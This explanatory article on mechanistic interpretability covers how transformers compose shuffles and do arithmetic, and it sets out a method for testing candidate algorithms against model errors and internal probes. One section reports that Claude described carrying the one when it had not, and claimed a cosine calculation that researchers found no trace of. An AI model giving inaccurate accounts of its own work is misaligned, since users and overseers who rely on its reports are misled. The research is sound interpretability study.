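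The parallel algorithm needs a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. With three objects, every shuffle is equivalent to optionally swapping the first two and then rotating all three by zero, one or two places. Shuffle 2, for example, is a swap and then a rotation by one place. A rotation counts forwards if an even number of swaps came before it and backwards otherwise. In the example, both rotations come after two swaps, so they add up to two places, which takes ABC to CAB. The three swaps are equivalent to one, and swapping the first two objects of CAB gives ACB. A network can do this counting across the whole sequence at once. Nobody knows a similar method for five objects, and *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes it as an open question when training favours such shortcuts.

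The parity-associative algorithm first uses a few layers to find the parity of the overall rearrangement, which is whether it takes an odd or even number of two-object swaps. Shuffles 1, 2 and 4 take one swap each and shuffle 3 takes two, so the total is five, which is odd. Only three of the six possible arrangements, ACB, BAC and CBA, have odd parity. The algorithm then uses an associative procedure to choose among those three.

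### Comparing outputs with internal tests

Outputs can rule out the sequential algorithm because the trained models were almost always right on sequences of close to 100 shuffles, far more than that algorithm could follow in 12 layers.

Li and colleagues also used outputs to separate the trained models into two types. They measured the sequence length at which accuracy fell below 98%, both for the exact arrangement and for its parity alone. In some models, the parity stayed accurate on longer sequences than the arrangement did, as we'd expect from the parity-associative algorithm, which finds the parity separately. In the others, both accuracies fell below 98% at the same length, as we'd expect from the associative algorithm.

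These cut-off lengths leave other possibilities open. The parallel algorithm for three objects counts swaps and rotations separately, so a network using it might start getting the rotations wrong first and still get the parity right. The parity-associative algorithm also specifies how the network computes everything except the parity, and the cut-offs don't test that part.

For that, the researchers trained probes to read the arrangement and its parity from the activations at each position. With 100 shuffles, the algorithms make very different predictions about what a probe can read after six layers:

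| Algorithm | Positions where the arrangement is readable | When the parity is readable |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 6% | no earlier than the arrangement |
| Associative | 64% | no earlier than the arrangement |
| Parallel | 100%, if six layers are enough | within a fixed number of layers |
| Parity-associative | 64% | at every position, within a few layers |

Another test changes the first shuffle in a sequence, then restores the original activations, layer by layer, for the first few positions. It measures how many positions must be restored to recover the original answer. Under the sequential algorithm, this number should grow by one with each layer, because the effect of the first shuffle moves forward one position at a time. Under the associative algorithm, it should double with each layer. Under the parallel algorithm, restoring earlier positions should no longer recover the original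 answer once the final position has all the information needed to compute it.

The parity-associative algorithm makes a more specific prediction. If the change to the first shuffle also changes the final parity, the last position will already hold the wrong parity after the early layers. Restoring the earlier positions should then recover the rest of the answer but leave the parity wrong. Some of the models showed this pattern.

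The models formed two clusters, one matching the associative algorithm and one the parity-associative algorithm. The probes and the restoration test always agreed on each model's cluster, and the cut-off lengths were consistent with it. In one parity-associative model for three objects, an attention head gave significantly more attention to odd shuffles than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the associative models did this at more than about 6% of lengths. The researchers found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithm in any model.

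### Sorting models without opening them

After establishing this agreement, Li and colleagues sorted further models by their accuracy curves alone after 10,000 training steps, before the full internal patterns had emerged. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two types. Pythia models tended to be associative if they had been trained on ordinary text, and parity-associative if they hadn't. First training a model to predict parity made it learn the parity-associative algorithm.

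This is one of the best results so far for output evidence, but it wasn't a blind test. The researchers first used internal tests to assign each model a type, then found that the accuracy curves differed between types. A few models fitted neither type. A stronger test would classify new models from their outputs, record the classifications, and only then run the probes.

The sorting works only on long enough sequences. In one experiment, the researchers trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences. All five were perfect at 25 shuffles, so testing only up to that length would not have distinguished the two types. When training moved on to 50, the associative models generalised but the parity-associative ones did not.

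The shortlist could easily have been incomplete. The sequential, parallel and associative algorithms came from earlier work, but Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative one. A researcher who listed only published algorithms would have missed the one that many of the models seem to use. The researcher could have noticed the gap from the cut-off lengths, because the associative algorithm doesn't explain why a model should still get the parity right at lengths where it gets the arrangement wrong.

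Li and colleagues call all these signatures "necessary, but not sufficient" for a model to be using an algorithm. The caution applies especially to the parity-associative algorithm, because its pseudo-code doesn't specify the function that combines whatever information the parity doesn't cover. Different training runs seem to represent this information differently and handle it in a fragile way. The algorithm is therefore an incomplete candidate, and it can't be run as a program until someone specifies that function.

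*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers trained to combine shuffles of five objects learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. An associative network should reuse the same steps at every length. The result might differ from what Li and colleagues found because they required an answer after every shuffle, so each long sequence also gave practice on all the shorter ones. Until someone tests that explanation, it's safer not to assume that a model uses the same algorithm at lengths where nobody has looked inside it.

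### A bag of heuristics

Arithmetic is a harder case because several groups have looked inside the same or closely related models and described their findings differently.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama 3 8B and 70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models problems such as 226 − 68, in which every number fit in one token. In Llama 3 8B, they looked for a small circuit that could produce the answers by itself, then tested it by replacing everything outside it with average activations. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. On this scale, 1 means the correct answer's logit, relative to the highest logit, is as high as in the whole model, and 0 means it is no higher than when every component's activations are replaced with their average.

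In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One, for example, raised the logits of all answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction fell in that range. Others responded to a number's last digit or its remainder after division. For 226 − 68, many of these small contributions add up to give 158 the highest logit. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is only part of a procedure, unlike the lexical overlap rule in HANS, which gives a complete answer by itself.

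They classified 91% of the top neurons as heuristics of some kind. The standard was fairly loose, since a neuron qualified if a heuristic predicted at least 60% of the problems that activated it most.

Two experiments tested whether the neurons mattered. In one, the researchers switched off all the neurons for a single heuristic. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the heuristic applied to, and by less on other problems. In the other, they switched off the neurons whose heuristics applied to each problem. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

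These experiments are good evidence that the neurons contribute to the answers they seem to support, but weaker evidence that no larger procedure organises them. A network that ran an orderly algorithm for adding digits would also need neurons that respond to particular digits, and switching those neurons off would cause errors in sums containing those digits.

The account is weakest at explaining the model's mistakes. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, more heuristics applied on average to the problems the model got wrong, contrary to the researchers' initial suspicion that it fails when too few apply. The heuristics' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower when the model was wrong, but this difference is of very little help in predicting which wrong answer the model will give. The circuit may also be missing something that matters for errors, since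 the researchers located it using only problems that the model got right.

A researcher could turn the bag of heuristics into a proper candidate by writing a program that adds up their contributions and picks the answer with the highest total. The researcher could then compare the program's wrong answers with the model's.

### Digits and circles

Another study of Llama 3 8B, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024), began with the model's errors. Levy and Geva asked it to add several numbers at once, such as 132 + 238 + 324 + 139. If the model represented each number as a noisy quantity, most wrong answers should be close to the correct sum, 833. Instead, it was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When it added seven numbers, most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100.

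Levy and Geva also report that about 80% of errors affected a single digit, which was often not the last one. The position of the wrong digit counts against a noisy quantity, but the 80% figure alone doesn't, because an answer that is off by one differs in only one digit 90% of the time.

The researchers then used probes to look inside the network. Probes for the separate decimal digits recovered the whole number 91% of the time, while probes for its overall value did so less than 1% of the time. Each digit seemed to be represented on its own circle, with 9 next to 0. When the researchers moved one digit halfway round its circle, which should change 375 to 325, for example, the model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time and came close about half the time. Replacing the number at random would succeed 0.1% of the time. So the elimination based on errors held up, although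 the model probably represents numbers in other ways too.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also add the digits separately. They ran 347 + 231 (578) and replaced the activations of the "units" neurons with those from 261 + 512 (773). If separate groups of neurons handle separate digits, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, swaps like this produced exactly the predicted answer in 51% of cases for the units digit, 33% for the tens digit and 68.5% for the hundreds digit. In the 70B version, the figures were between 15% and 34%.

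The researchers present this as evidence of something more structured than a bag of heuristics. But the sums in their main tests had no carries, so each digit of the correct answer depended only on its own column. The groups of neurons were also large, covering about 60% of the neurons per layer in Llama 3 8B. Swapping that many neurons can show that information about the digits is separable without showing how the network adds them. The researchers report that sums with carries, which are the better test, use the same mechanisms.

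Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a third account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number by its position on a straight line, which encodes its size, and on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They propose that the models add with a version of the Clock algorithm.

Researchers replaced GPT-J's activations for a number with values calculated from the circles and the line. These values raised the correct answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 6.1 for a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions and 8.3 for the real activations. However, the researchers could not find the step in which the network combines the angles, and that step distinguishes Clock from rivals such as Pizza. The evidence was also weaker for Llama, which they think may use additional algorithms.

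Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a group of neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds on each of these circles separately. For 6 + 8, the results are 0 on the circle that repeats every 2, 4 on the one that repeats every 5, and 4 on the one that repeats every 10. The model uses the same neurons for questions about months. Moving the result along all the circles together changed the month the model gave, as the account predicts. However, the researchers had to make the circles many times stronger than normal to get this effect, and they call their account "compelling, but incomplete".

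### Which accounts could errors have excluded?

GPT-J is useful here because it makes many mistakes. It was wrong on 19.5% of sums of two numbers below 100. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was ten too small 45.7% of the time and ten too large 27.9% of the time.

Dropped carries are not the main reason the model's answers are sometimes ten too small. The model can only drop a carry when the units digits add up to ten or more, which happens in about 45% of random sums. If dropped carries had caused these errors, it would have happened in all of the sums involved. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that it happened no more often than with other errors. By the paper's figures, there were more than 400 errors of this size, which is plenty to detect such a difference.

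The errors separate some accounts of addition much better than others:

| Candidate | Errors it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noisy quantities | Close to the answer, such as 831 for 833 | Ruled out for Llama 3 8B |
| Longhand with dropped carries | Ten too small, only on sums with a carry | Ruled out for GPT-J as the main cause |
| Separate digits | One wrong digit, with the others right | Survives |
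| Circles | Often off by exactly ten | Survives |
| Bag of heuristics | Depends on the heuristics' exact contributions | Not yet tested |

A researcher could separate the surviving candidates further by counting two kinds of error on sums with a 0 in the tens place, such as 504. If the network represents each digit on its own circle, a tens digit that slips back by one from 0 should become 9, so the network would answer 594. If it also keeps track of the number's rough size, it should answer 494 instead.

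The bag of heuristics and the circles both come from studies of GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models don't fully explain the disagreement. The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. For example, a neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 5 can be described as a heuristic or as reading a circle that repeats every 10. Nikankin and colleagues argue that such periodic patterns are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the most important neurons with periodic functions and recovered about 75% of the performance that the neurons' real values gave, which leaves some room for both accounts to be right.

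Tokenization limits the comparison with other models. Llama 3, GPT-J and Pythia write answers this short as one token, so the lookahead rule, which describes writing digits from left to right, doesn't apply to them. Gemma 2 9B uses one token per digit, and Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for each digit in it. But Nikankin and colleagues warn that their own conclusions might not hold for models that tokenize numbers this way.

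### Asking the model how it did it

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, added 36 and 59. They found that it computed both the rough estimate and the exact last digit described earlier. One set of internal features responded to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and led to an answer near 92. Another responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and led to an answer ending in 5.

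The same last-digit feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of a journal's 36th volume. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, this is good evidence that the feature has the function they attributed to it.

None of this matches Claude's explanation that it carried the one. The researchers also traced how Claude reached its answer in the conversation where it gave that explanation. They found the same features as before, so Claude had not switched to longhand addition there.

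A model's description of itself as adding by carrying is weak evidence that it does, because most written explanations of addition involve carrying, and the model would probably produce that description whichever method it used.

The example is also limited to one sum in one older model, and the tracing method works on a simplified copy of the network. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The evidence is therefore stronger for the features they tested by intervention than for the absence of a carry, since the method might have missed one.

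A model can use the steps it writes down before it answers, but even these aren't always a reliable account of what it computed. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found an internal step that matched Claude's written working. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. A model's own description can suggest a candidate algorithm, which then needs the same tests as any other.

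### What to record before looking inside

It's easy to look inside a network and find support for whatever candidate you had in mind. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose principles to make this less likely, based on similar problems in neuroscience. They distinguish information a network contains from information it uses, and showing that a component matters from showing what it does. They also note that results can depend on how they're measured. The principles fit well with the work described here, but they are argued from past cases and haven't been tested as a procedure.

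Before opening the network, a researcher should write down:

1. The exact weights, prompts and settings, with the network's answers and its estimated lapse rate. Another training run may have learned a different algorithm.
2. The code for every surviving candidate, and the evidence against each one already eliminated.
3. For each survivor, the intermediate variable to look for, the tokens and layers where it should appear, and the exact output expected after a swap. The prediction should also include something that the swap ought to leave alone, such as the last digit.
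4. The type of probe, the way of altering the inputs, and the score that will count as a pass. A control, such as a network with random weights or a swap of unrelated neurons, shows what score to expect by chance.

The swaps should use inputs for which the surviving candidates predict different answers. It also helps to run the whole test on a small network built to use one of the candidates. If the test can't detect the algorithm there, a negative result on the real network is little evidence that the algorithm is absent.

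### When to go back to the shortlist

If a probe can read the carry but swapping it doesn't change the answer, the network contains the information without using it there, and the candidate fails as written. The researcher should still check other layers before discarding it entirely, because networks can compensate for interference. Hu and colleagues cite work in which later components partly made up for the loss of attention heads, by an amount that varied across inputs.

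If the swap changes the answer, but not to the predicted one, the component matters but probably has a different role from the one in the candidate algorithm. The researcher can analyze the unexpected answers as a new error pattern, just like ordinary mistakes.

The researcher should also reopen the shortlist after finding a variable that no candidate includes, such as parity. They should then write a candidate that includes the variable, work out which outputs would distinguish that candidate from the others, and test it on inputs that were not used to find the variable. The shortlist should also be reopened if swapping a variable from an eliminated candidate changes the network's answers as that candidate predicts. In that case, one of the assumptions behind the elimination was probably wrong, or the network uses that algorithm on only some inputs.

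Two candidates may also pass every internal test, as the two formulas for XOR did. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) notes that recent studies have found distinct circuits for equivalent behaviour. If no further swap can separate the candidates, an accurate report would list both, or the family they belong to.

Sometimes no candidate survives. The researcher should first check whether the network was performing the intended task and whether the internal test works on a network with a known algorithm. If so, the researcher can separate the inputs where the best candidate succeeds from those where it fails, and look for a different procedure in each group. Another option is to start inside the network by finding the components that produce the answer, describing what they do, and turning that description into a new program.

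That program might be a long list of small rules, but it can still be a good candidate if it predicts the network's mistakes on new inputs better than a shorter program does. If it doesn't, the ruled-out candidates are still worth reporting. For example, GPT-J's errors are evidence against dropped carries whichever account of its neurons is right.
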